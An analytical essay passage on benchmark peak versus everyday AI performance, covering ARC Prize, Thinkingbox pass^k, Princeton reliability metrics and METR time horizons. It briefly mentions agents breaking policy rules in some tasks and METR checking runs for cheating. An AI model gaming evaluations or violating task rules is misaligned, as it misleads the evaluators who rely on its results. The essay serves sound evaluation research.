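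ARC Prize left the run off the leaderboard and explained why the 82% score was too high. Earlier answers were more often right, and the puzzles o3 never answered tended to be ones it also failed at lower settings. The medium run returned answers to 93 of the 100 puzzles, so ARC Prize kept it and marked the other seven wrong. Leaving those seven out would have raised the score from 53% to about 57%.

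This seems a sensible way to treat incomplete runs, but a customer who chose high effort that week would have experienced each timeout as a failure. For that customer, the 30% was close to the everyday score, even if it depended on OpenAI's servers as much as on the model.

OpenAI confirmed that the two versions of o3 were different models, and ARC Prize lists what else had changed:

- OpenAI did not offer the preview's level of compute in the released product.
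- OpenAI said it had not trained the released model directly on ARC-AGI, though the model had probably met some of the public puzzles online.
- The released model could process images, while the preview handled only text.
- OpenAI had tuned the released model for chat and other product uses.

Because so many things changed at once, the shortfall does not isolate the effect of compute. Running the released model with 1,024 samples would have helped separate the causes, but ARC Prize reports no such run.

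Readers could tell from the conditions printed in December that few customers would see the 87.5% performance, since few would pay for 172 times the compute. They had much less reason to doubt the 75.7%, which took six samples and about a minute per puzzle. To avoid being misled by that score, they needed to know that OpenAI would release a different model under the same name.

### ARC Prize's current rules

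ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* now covers most of the conditions that caused trouble with o3. ARC Prize calculates costs from public retail prices and caps spending at $10,000 per run. It often tests a model at several reasoning efforts and promises to explain any it leaves out. Models get no tools, such as web search or code execution, unless the published settings list them. According to the notes in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, missing answers count as wrong, and the main chart plots each score against cost per task, with a line joining the same model's results at different efforts.

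Results from 2026 show how the rules are applied. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.0% on ARC-AGI-1 at low effort for $0.67 per puzzle, and 92.5% at maximum effort for $2.33. A buyer can decide whether the extra 4.5 points are worth about three and a half times the price. The same announcement omits the maximum-effort score on the harder ARC-AGI-2, citing timeouts. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that a short testing window left time for only one effort setting on ARC-AGI-3.

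### Two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, the newest version, replaces the static puzzles with small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people needed, so it is not simply the share of games completed.

Because a game can last for hundreds of turns, a model's score depends heavily on what the harness lets it remember. OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI built a version that kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. With this version, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3%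 to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

OpenAI argued that these settings match the way people use its models in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool. According to the technology news site The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standardised set-up without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair. Both arguments are sound, because a common interface is better for ranking models from different companies, while a provider's own settings are better for predicting what its customers will get.

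ARC Prize now reports both. In its Standard harness, every model has the same minimal interface and has to decide which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's own developer designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores and total costs for the semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap in points |
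|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 | 61.5 |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are 37.2 points apart, but they come from different levels of reasoning effort. At equal effort, the gap ranges from 35.9 to 80.5 points. A reader who saw only the Standard column would conclude that reasoning effort matters enormously for this model, but the scores in the other column hardly change with effort.

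The peak score here is also the one closer to everyday use. Customers of ChatGPT and Codex get the memory features, and the runs that used them were cheaper at every effort level. In the o3 case, by contrast, the higher score depended on compute that OpenAI did not sell. Whether the lower of two scores is the realistic one therefore depends on how each was obtained.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code. ARC Prize attributes that performance to the model and its tools together, because the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

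Labels help only if reports include them with the score. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes many reports that compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. The Next Web had made the same comparison in its own launch coverage. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra.

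### Gaps in the rules

All twelve Astra runs cost more than $17,000, although the policy caps the cost of a semi-private run at $10,000. ARC Prize publishes the costs but does not explain the exception. There was a good case for waiving the cap, since enforcing it would have excluded all of these results, but a reader of the policy would not expect runs that cost almost five times the limit.

A larger gap is that each score comes from a single run. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 35.2% with no reasoning and 17.5% with low effort. A little reasoning may lower the score in that set-up, or one of the runs may have been unusual, and one run of each is not enough to tell which. The 99.9% has a related weakness because it is the highest of six single runs, which average 98.3%.

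If the 100 semi-private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 are independent, the standard deviation between repeated runs due to chance is at most √(p(1 − p)/100), where p is the expected score. That is 5 points for a score near 50% and about 3 points for one near 88%. The released o3's shortfall of more than 20 points is therefore too large to be bad luck, but chance alone could explain a difference of a point or two between models.

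### Did the expensive score predict ordinary performance?

When ARC Prize announced o3's 87.5% score, it noted that it could pay a person about $5 to solve a puzzle. It told readers to expect the cost of AI to fall rapidly and to plan for models to compete with human work "within a fairly short timeline". Readers can check that forecast against later results on the semi-private puzzles.

| Date | Model | Score | Cost per puzzle |
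|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| December 2024 | o3-preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | $26 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 65.7% | $0.51 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | $0.49 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 87.5% | about $44 (presumed) |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, low effort | 88.0% | $0.67 |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash, max effort | 89.0% | $0.02 |

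The GPT-5 result is from The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*, the two Gemini results are from the *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)*, and the last row is from ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* (2026). The price of scoring at the 87.5% level fell from thousands of dollars per puzzle to two cents in 19 months, a factor of roughly 200,000. The DeepSeek model still scores 84.0% at low effort. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at 98.5%.

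The peak score was a much better guide than the everyday scores of the time to what ordinary models would soon do. Someone relying on GPT-4o's 5%, or even the released o3's 53%, would have been badly surprised by 2026. But the peak was a poor guide to OpenAI's next product. Eight months after the announcement, GPT-5 was still 10 points below even the six-sample score.

There is some reason to expect this pattern elsewhere. Chollet and colleagues describe a harness by the company Poetiq that repeatedly refined a model's answers, which in late 2025 raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and its cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. They predicted that developers would eventually build general improvements of this kind into their commercial systems. By July 2026 DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 61.4% on ARC-AGI-2 for $0.04 per puzzle, although it is unclear from its score whether such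 refinement was the cause. Both successes come from one family of benchmarks during a period of very fast progress, so they don't establish how often an expensive result becomes cheap or how long it takes.

It is less certain that the ability behind the score also became ordinary. Chollet and colleagues believe that models now overfit ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, so familiarity with this type of puzzle inflates their scores. Their evidence is that Gemini 3 Deep Think referred in its reasoning to the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to numbers, although the prompt gave the grids only as numbers and did not mention colours. They cannot say how much this familiarity helps. The Decoder goes further and reports that laboratories tune their systems to the benchmark's particular logic.

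The released o3 scored under 3% on ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in September 2026 but 3.26% on ARC-AGI-3. Cheap models have therefore matched o3-preview's score without showing much skill at unfamiliar games. But the strongest models do well on all three versions, so their gains probably come not only from familiarity with the old puzzles.

A peak score is far more useful for planning when it is reported with its cost. At ARC Prize's current estimate, the price of the 87.5% result had to fall about 900-fold to match the $5 paid to a person, and by June 2026 it had fallen several times further. The six-sample result, which scored 75.7%, needed only a fivefold fall, and by November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro had roughly matched it for less than a dollar. The scores alone would not have shown how much closer the six-sample result was to everyday use.

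## Agents given the same task twenty times

ARC Prize runs each model once per setting, so its leaderboard can't show whether a model that solved a puzzle would solve it again. That matters for an agent that issues refunds or manages staff accounts. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models on 507 business tasks, with 20 attempts per model at each task. The model that solved the most tasks at least once was far from the best at solving them all 20 times.

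### How Thinkingbox marks an attempt

The tasks run in Thinkingbox, which is test software from Microsoft. They are set in five invented organisations: an online shop, a hotel group, a car insurer, and the internal helpdesks of a bank and a consulting firm. An agent might have to cancel part of an order, move a booking or give an employee access to a program. It has 27 to 38 tools, depending on the organisation, and a policy manual of up to 3,684 words.

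Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, plays the customer or employee. It always opens with the same message, which often leaves out something the agent needs, and it supplies the missing information only if the agent asks. Its later wording varies, so the 20 attempts are more like helping 20 customers with the same problem than repeating one conversation 20 times.

The software resets the database before each attempt and afterwards compares it with the one correct final state. The agent may reach that state by any sequence of steps, but the attempt fails if the database has a wrong value, a missing record or an extra one, such as a duplicate ticket. In 30 tasks, the agent's last message must also meet a requirement, such as not revealing confidential information about a hotel. In the other 477, an agent could make the right change, describe it wrongly to the customer and still pass.

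In one failed attempt, a bank employee with read-only access to a program asked for permission to edit. The bank's policy was to treat this as a new access request. The agent tried to grant the permission directly, got an error because the employee already had access, and never recovered.

Failures like this can be hard to detect. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 of the models. In 81% of them, the agent had used a tool that changes records and had ended the conversation normally. In 67%, the last tool response also contained no error, so anyone judging by the conversation alone would have counted most of these tasks as done.

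### A different ranking for each measure

The table gives results for eight of the 18 models. The last three columns divide the 507 tasks by how many of the 20 attempts succeeded.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@20 | Published pass^20 | All 20 | Some | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 47.53% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 30.62% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
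| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.91% | 86.79% | 22.00% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 59.19% | 88.56% | 25.36% | 102 | 347 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 46.89% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 17.60% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.28% | 84.81% | 11.75% | 44 | 386 | 77 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.09% | 56.21% | 15.53% | 70 | 215 | 222 |

Kimi-K3 has the highest pass@20 of all 18 models but a pass^20 of only 17.60%. Claude Opus 5 leads on pass@1 and pass^20 but is ninth on pass@20. GPT-6 Astra is fifth on pass@1, second on pass^20 and eleventh on pass@20.

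Astra and Kimi-K3 are less than a point apart on pass@1, but Astra was much more consistent from one attempt to the next. It either always or never solved three-quarters of the tasks. Kimi-K3 had mixed results on four-fifths of the tasks, succeeding in some attempts and failing in others. Astra resembles the imaginary Agent A and Kimi-K3 resembles Agent B.

Chance could explain some of the ranking on pass@1, where the 95% confidence intervals of Sonnet 4.6, Astra and Kimi-K3 overlap almost completely. It is much less likely to explain the reversal between Astra and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 leads Astra by 7 points on pass@1 but trails it by 16 on pass^20, where their intervals are far apart.

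### Why GPT-5.2's pass^20 is higher than its count

GPT-5.2 succeeded in all 20 runs on 44 tasks, or 8.7% of the total, but its published pass^20 is 11.75%. The published figure is higher because Li and colleagues raise each task's success rate to the twentieth power, so a task with 19 successes counts as 36% of a perfect one, and a task with 18 as 12%. With 20 runs and a k of 20, the unbiased formula would count only the tasks solved every time, giving 8.7%. Grok-4.3 did not succeed in all 20 runs on any task, yet its published pass^20 is 0.72%.

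They chose this formula because the unbiased one gives zero to every task with fewer than k successes, so it hardly separates the weaker models. That is reasonable, but many readers will take 11.75% to be a share of tasks. The plain count, which appears in the same table, is easier to understand.

The formula also changes the ranking. Kimi-K3 is ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 by 25 points on pass@1 and is also ahead on published pass^20, but the number of tasks solved on all attempts was 70 for Opus 4.6 and 68 for Kimi-K3.

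The row for Claude Opus 5 seems to be an exception that uses the plain count, since its 47.53% is exactly 241 divided by 507. The other formula would almost certainly give a higher figure, because 160 tasks had between 1 and 19 successes. Opus 5's lead over Astra is therefore probably larger than the published 0.6 points. On the plain count, the lead is 10 tasks, or 2 points.

The simulated user may also have been less reliable in GPT-5.2's conversations. Li and colleagues had two models check 19,390 of the simulated user's replies for contradictions and unsupported claims. The models flagged 23.9% of the replies in GPT-5.2's conversations and 1.7% in Claude Opus 5's. Human reviewers confirmed only about half of a sample of flagged replies, so the true rates are probably lower. Still, some of GPT-5.2's failures may have started with wrong information from the simulated user.

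### How many runs a small improvement needs

Few testers can afford 20 runs of every task. Most papers on agents report pass@1 from a single run of each task, according to Bjarnason and colleagues. Their comparison of Devstral-2 in two harnesses was part of a larger experiment, in which they ran three models in two harnesses at two randomness settings, ten times each on 500 programming tasks, or 60,000 attempts in all. The standard deviation of the score between full runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

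Suppose two agents are equally good and a tester runs each once. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points per run, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points. Their scores will differ by at least 2 points in about a third of such comparisons.

The number of runs needed per agent follows from a standard formula:

runs ≈ 15.7 × (standard deviation / improvement)²

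This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement at the usual 5% significance level. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated these requirements for the lowest, median and highest variation they observed:

| Real improvement | Standard deviation 0.7 | Standard deviation 1.5 | Standard deviation 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
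| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

On a benchmark of 500 tasks, testing a claimed gain of 2 points typically takes nine runs of each agent, and testing a gain of 1 point takes four times as many. With 100 similar tasks, scores would vary more by chance, so a tester would need about five times as many runs.

Setting the randomness to zero does not make repeated runs identical. The servers that run the models still introduce tiny rounding differences, and one different word can change everything after it. In two zero-randomness runs on the same task, the model Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run searched a single file and put the fix in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole folder and succeeded. Zero randomness can also reduce accuracy. It lowered the average score of another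 model, DeepSWE-preview, from 31.4% to 20.4% in one harness.

Running each task more times does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. With 10,140 attempts per model, chance variation between runs adds at most half a point to the standard error of a Thinkingbox pass@1. The published standard error for Claude Opus 5 is 1.9 points, so nearly all of it comes from having only 507 tasks. Its lead of 1.1 points over GPT-5.4 is too small to establish which model is better at this kind of work in general.

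### Princeton's four dimensions of reliability

Repeating a task under the same conditions tests only one kind of reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University also changed the conditions. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench.

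The researchers ran every task five times. They then reworded the instructions in five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of a hurried user, made some tool calls fail, and changed the names and formats of data fields. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100, that it had succeeded.

They group the results into four dimensions, which they took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

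- Consistency measures whether repeated runs end the same way, take similar steps and use similar amounts of time and money.
- Robustness is accuracy under changed wording, faults or formats, divided by normal accuracy and capped at 1.
- Predictability measures how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results. It is 1 minus the average squared difference between the confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure.
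- Safety is 1 minus the share of tasks in which the agent broke a rule, multiplied by the average severity of those violations.

Overall reliability is the average of the first three. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of this average because averaging would hide rare disasters, as when an agent behaves well 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%. They recommend treating safety as a hard requirement.

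The safety score has a milder form of the same problem, because it multiplies frequency by severity. One agent on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* broke a rule in 6% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is medium and 1 is high. Its safety score of 0.97 sounds more reassuring than those two numbers, though the tracker publishes them too.

### Did reliability rise less than accuracy?

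The main finding is that two years of new models brought large gains in accuracy but only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Princeton reports that the newest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

Accuracy and overall reliability use different scales, which complicates the comparison. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. An agent that fails five out of six tasks still gets 0.69 for reliability, so that score had little room to rise.

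The three parts of the average also differ. Predictability ranges from 0.43 to 0.84 and tends to rise with accuracy. Robustness is at least 0.84 for every agent. The finding is most convincing for consistency, where the agent with 80.0% accuracy scores 0.77 and one with 27.6% accuracy scores 0.76.

The near-perfect scores for robustness to faults may be partly due to an easy test. The researchers made one tool call in five fail, but according to their published pseudocode, the testing software then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. Only about a tenth of the faults would remain after the retries, so the agent would receive an error on roughly 2% of calls.

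Agents had more trouble with reworded instructions, where scores range from 0.76 to 0.96. The most sensitive agent therefore lost about a quarter of its accuracy when the same request was worded differently. Most headline scores come from one fixed wording, so they don't show this loss.

### Full marks for always failing

Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency by averaging (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do. It also scores 1 if all five fail. In the tracker, the agent with the lowest accuracy, 16.7%, has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, at 0.80.

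Thinkingbox provides a more extreme example. MiniMax-M2.5 failed all 20 attempts on 504 of the 507 tasks, so the formula would give it a score above 0.99. Claude Opus 5 could not score above 0.94 on the same tasks, because it passed some attempts and failed others on 160 of them.

The researchers intended this, because they wanted a measure that does not depend on accuracy. Failures that always occur on the same tasks are easier to manage, since developers can study them and users can learn to avoid them. To the objection that capable models will be reliable anyway, the researchers reply that this is true of a perfect agent, but current agents are far from perfect, and two with the same accuracy can differ widely in reliability. Astra and Kimi-K3 are an example. Outcome consistency is therefore worth reporting alongside accuracy, but it can't rank agents by itself. Pass^k never rewards failure,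 but it combines accuracy and consistency in one number.

Consistent failure can also do harm. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents on 97 data-analysis tasks based on industrial quality control, with three attempts at each. Pass@3 was between 23% and 37%, and pass^3 between 10% and 29%. In 18 of the tasks, a check showed that a factory process was unstable, and the agent should have changed course. On the first attempt, ten of the 13 agents got all 18 wrong. In 216 of the 234 first attempts at these tasks, the agent still calculated a quality measure that is valid only for a stable process. A manager who ran such an agent three times could easily get the same invalid analysis each time and take the agreement as confirmation.

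Outcome consistency scores are also too high when there are only a few runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but with five runs it scores 0.2 on average, because some tasks split 4–1 or 5–0 by luck. Princeton says the score is meant to describe the observed runs, not to estimate an underlying rate. An earlier version of the formula made scores too low by giving zero to every task without a unanimous result. It was changed after four readers pointed out the mistake, so scores from the preprint are not comparable with the current ones.

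### When the task is at fault

A wrong answer key can make a good agent look unreliable. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues (2025) had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answers and ambiguous instructions.

A perfect agent tested on 50 tasks, 24 of which have wrong answer keys, would fail those 24 every time and pass the other 26 every time. It would score 52% on pass@1 and on pass^k for any k, and 100% if the faulty tasks were removed. Its outcome consistency would be 1 with or without the faulty tasks, because it would get the same result on every attempt at a given task.

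The Princeton comparison of the full and corrected sets fits this reasoning. On the corrected set, accuracy rose for all the agents, and predictability and safety improved for almost all of them. Predictability improved most, because an agent that is rightly confident looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. So faulty tasks lower pass^k and several other measures of reliability, but not necessarily all of them.

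The same doubt applies to the 106 Thinkingbox tasks that Claude Opus 5 never solved. High pass@20 scores help resolve it, because a task that any model has solved must be solvable. Kimi-K3 failed all 20 attempts on only 31 tasks, so it solved at least 75 of those 106. At most 31 of the 507 tasks, or 6%, can be impossible.

Ambiguous tasks are harder to rule out. If a policy has two plausible readings, a consistent agent may choose the wrong one all 20 times, while an inconsistent agent sometimes chooses the right one. Li and colleagues checked every task by hand and revised or removed those whose policy supported conflicting outcomes, which should have limited the problem.

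### Assisting a person or acting alone

An agent needs to be more reliable when its output is the final action than when a person reviews its work before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues, who draw this distinction, think an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable when it acts without review. Programming assistants became popular despite their errors because a programmer can reject a bad suggestion.

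For an assistant, then, success on every run matters less, and pass@1 and the time spent on checking matter more. But the supervisor has to check the records themselves. In Thinkingbox, most failed attempts ended with a normal-looking conversation, so a supervisor who read only the agent's closing message would approve many wrong changes.

Pass@20 is even harder to put to practical use for this kind of work. The test software has the correct final state to check against and resets the database before every attempt, but a company has neither advantage. If an agent refunds the wrong order, the next attempt starts from a database that already contains the mistake. In 43% of the failed attempts that Li and colleagues examined, the agent had left behind an extra, unwanted change. A company could reach Kimi-K3's 93.89% only if it could test changes on a copy of its data and recognise the right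 one.

An unattended system does not necessarily need a high pass^20. If a company sends 1,000 varied requests like those in Thinkingbox straight to an agent, the expected number of errors depends only on pass@1. The company could expect about 346 errors with GPT-5.4 and 417 with GPT-6 Astra, so it would be better off with GPT-5.4, even though Astra's pass^20 is much higher.

Astra is a better choice than GPT-5.4 if the company can identify beforehand the requests Astra always handles correctly and give the rest to staff. Astra solved 231 of the 507 tasks every time, while GPT-5.4 solved 128. Claude Opus 5 would be better than either under both arrangements, but it would still make about 335 errors in 1,000 unscreened requests.

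Even 20 successes in a row are weak evidence that an agent can be trusted to do a task unsupervised. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time has a 36% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row. With 95% confidence, such a run shows only that the true success rate is above about 86%, so the agent could still make almost 140 errors in 1,000 requests. A tester would need about 300 successes in a row to show with the same confidence that an agent fails less than once in 100 attempts.

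## METR's time horizons at 50% and 80% reliability

An agent's success rate on short business tasks, such as those in Thinkingbox, is a poor guide to how it would do on longer work. METR, a research nonprofit, estimates an agent's time horizon, which is the task length at which its success rate falls to a chosen level. METR measures task length by the time a human expert would need. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The agent itself usually works several times faster than the expert.

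*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the 50% horizon, which became METR's headline score. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is always shorter.

### From human times to a curve

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Skilled contractors attempt each task against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which a single very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average.
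2. Staff try the agent on a small development set of tasks, choose a harness that suits it and fix failures that have nothing to do with its ability.
3. They run the agent six times on each task in a separate, larger test set, with limits on tokens and time, and check the runs for cheating.
4. They fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.

METR chooses the harness on separate tasks, so it can't just keep whichever one does best on the final test. The result mixes peak and everyday conditions, because the harness is tuned to the model but every attempt counts, including failures.

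The curve is a logistic one, which falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones. For a task of length t, METR's formula amounts to:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Halving the length of a task multiplies the odds of success by 2^β. Solving for the length at which the success rate is p gives:

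horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For p = 80%, the part in the first brackets is 1/4. An agent with an h of 4 hours and a β of 1 therefore has an 80% horizon of 1 hour. A lower β gives a flatter curve and a shorter 80% horizon.

| | β = 1 | β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 80% horizon | 1 hour | 33 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 2.4 minutes | 20 seconds |

### Why METR publishes no 99% horizon

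The formula gives a 99% horizon for any agent, but METR declines to publish one. Measuring it accurately would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short. Very short tasks are harder to design, and it is harder to measure how long people take on them.

Showing a failure rate below 1% would take about 300 straight successes on different tasks of similar length, since repeating one task gives little evidence about the others. METR's whole suite has 228 tasks, ranging in length from one second to more than 20 hours.

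Measuring a 99% horizon would also require almost all the tasks to be free of faults. If 2% of the tasks at every length had a wrong answer key, even a perfect agent would score 98% and would have no 99% horizon. If β is 1, the same faults would shorten a 50% horizon of 4 hours only to about 3 hours 50 minutes.

### What happens near the horizon

A model can consistently succeed or consistently fail on individual tasks whose length is close to its 50% horizon. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a range that includes its 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

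Retrying would therefore help with only about a third of the tasks. Pass^k would level off at around a third as k increased.

Like pass@1, the 80% horizon does not show whether an agent always solves four-fifths of hour-long tasks and never solves the rest, or has an 80% chance of solving each one.

### How precise are the figures?

In March 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model on this measure, at 11 hours 59 minutes. Percentages in the same analysis imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 50% figure. Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the wide interval to the best models having nearly exhausted the benchmark.

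The suite has few long tasks. After METR enlarged it in early 2026, it had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of them. None takes longer than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

A handful of tasks can change a model's horizon considerably. About 15% of the suite is public, and excluding those tasks cuts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of that drop comes from a few machine-learning tasks that the model did very well on. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR considers the high scores legitimate.

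The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the task lengths are expert estimates, because METR had no valid human times for those tasks. METR puts 80% of these estimates within a factor of four. When task lengths are noisy, the longest ones are likely to be overestimates, which would inflate the horizons of the best models.

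METR's method can also understate horizons, because it ignores failed human attempts, even though a person giving up after five hours is a sign that the task is long. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for these failures raises horizons by 28–47%. In the same reanalysis, a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. METR's chart is therefore a better guide to the pace of progress than to what any one model can do.

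Even the pace depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its task suite, its estimate of the doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

### Have the two horizons grown at the same pace?

METR considers the 50% and 80% trends "very similar" and expects horizons at higher reliability to follow them. If so, readers can use the 50% trend to judge how fast more dependable performance is improving. Figures for individual models give some reason to doubt this. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) listed the METR results in the first two rows below when GPT-5 came out.

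| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 10 |

The measured 50% horizon grew about fivefold from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, while the 80% horizon grew less than threefold. But METR changed the tasks and the fitting method between those two measurements. GPT-5's 50% horizon is longer on the newer suite, at 3 hours 34 minutes, so the true growth was probably smaller.

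The shape of the curve may explain much of the remaining gap. With an h of 12 hours and a β of 1, the formula predicts success on 99.9% of one-minute tasks. If the agent fails a few easy tasks, perhaps through carelessness, the whole fitted curve has to be flatter to give those failures a higher probability. That lowers the 80% horizon. It also raises the 50% horizon, because there are no very long tasks to constrain the other end of the curve.

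METR tested this by refitting Opus 4.6's results as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A strictly better record had produced a lower headline score. Other reasonable analyses also bring the two horizons closer together (the figures marked "about" are worked back from METR's percentages):

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
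|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min | 10 |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passed | 9 h | over 2 h | under 4.5 |
| Adjusted for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 6 |
| Same slope for every model | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min | 5 |

In the last row's version, every model has the same β, so the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon and the two must grow at the same pace. METR found that this version predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than any alternative it tried. Nguyen and Fithian found that it was more accurate than METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures.

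This gives METR's view some support but does not prove that all models have the same slope. It may only mean that 228 tasks are too few to estimate a separate slope for each model. The choice between separate and shared slopes would matter even more at higher reliability. For Opus 4.6, the standard fit implies a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, while the shared slope implies about 2 minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian also question whether a doubling means the same thing at every length. They replaced the straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model's 50% horizon passes through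 the 2-to-30-minute range before its 80% horizon does. The two can therefore grow at different rates for a while even if ability rises steadily, so the ratios between them for a few models are weak evidence of a lasting divergence.

### Passing the tests and doing the job

All these horizons come from self-contained tasks that a program can score. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when METR scores the work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

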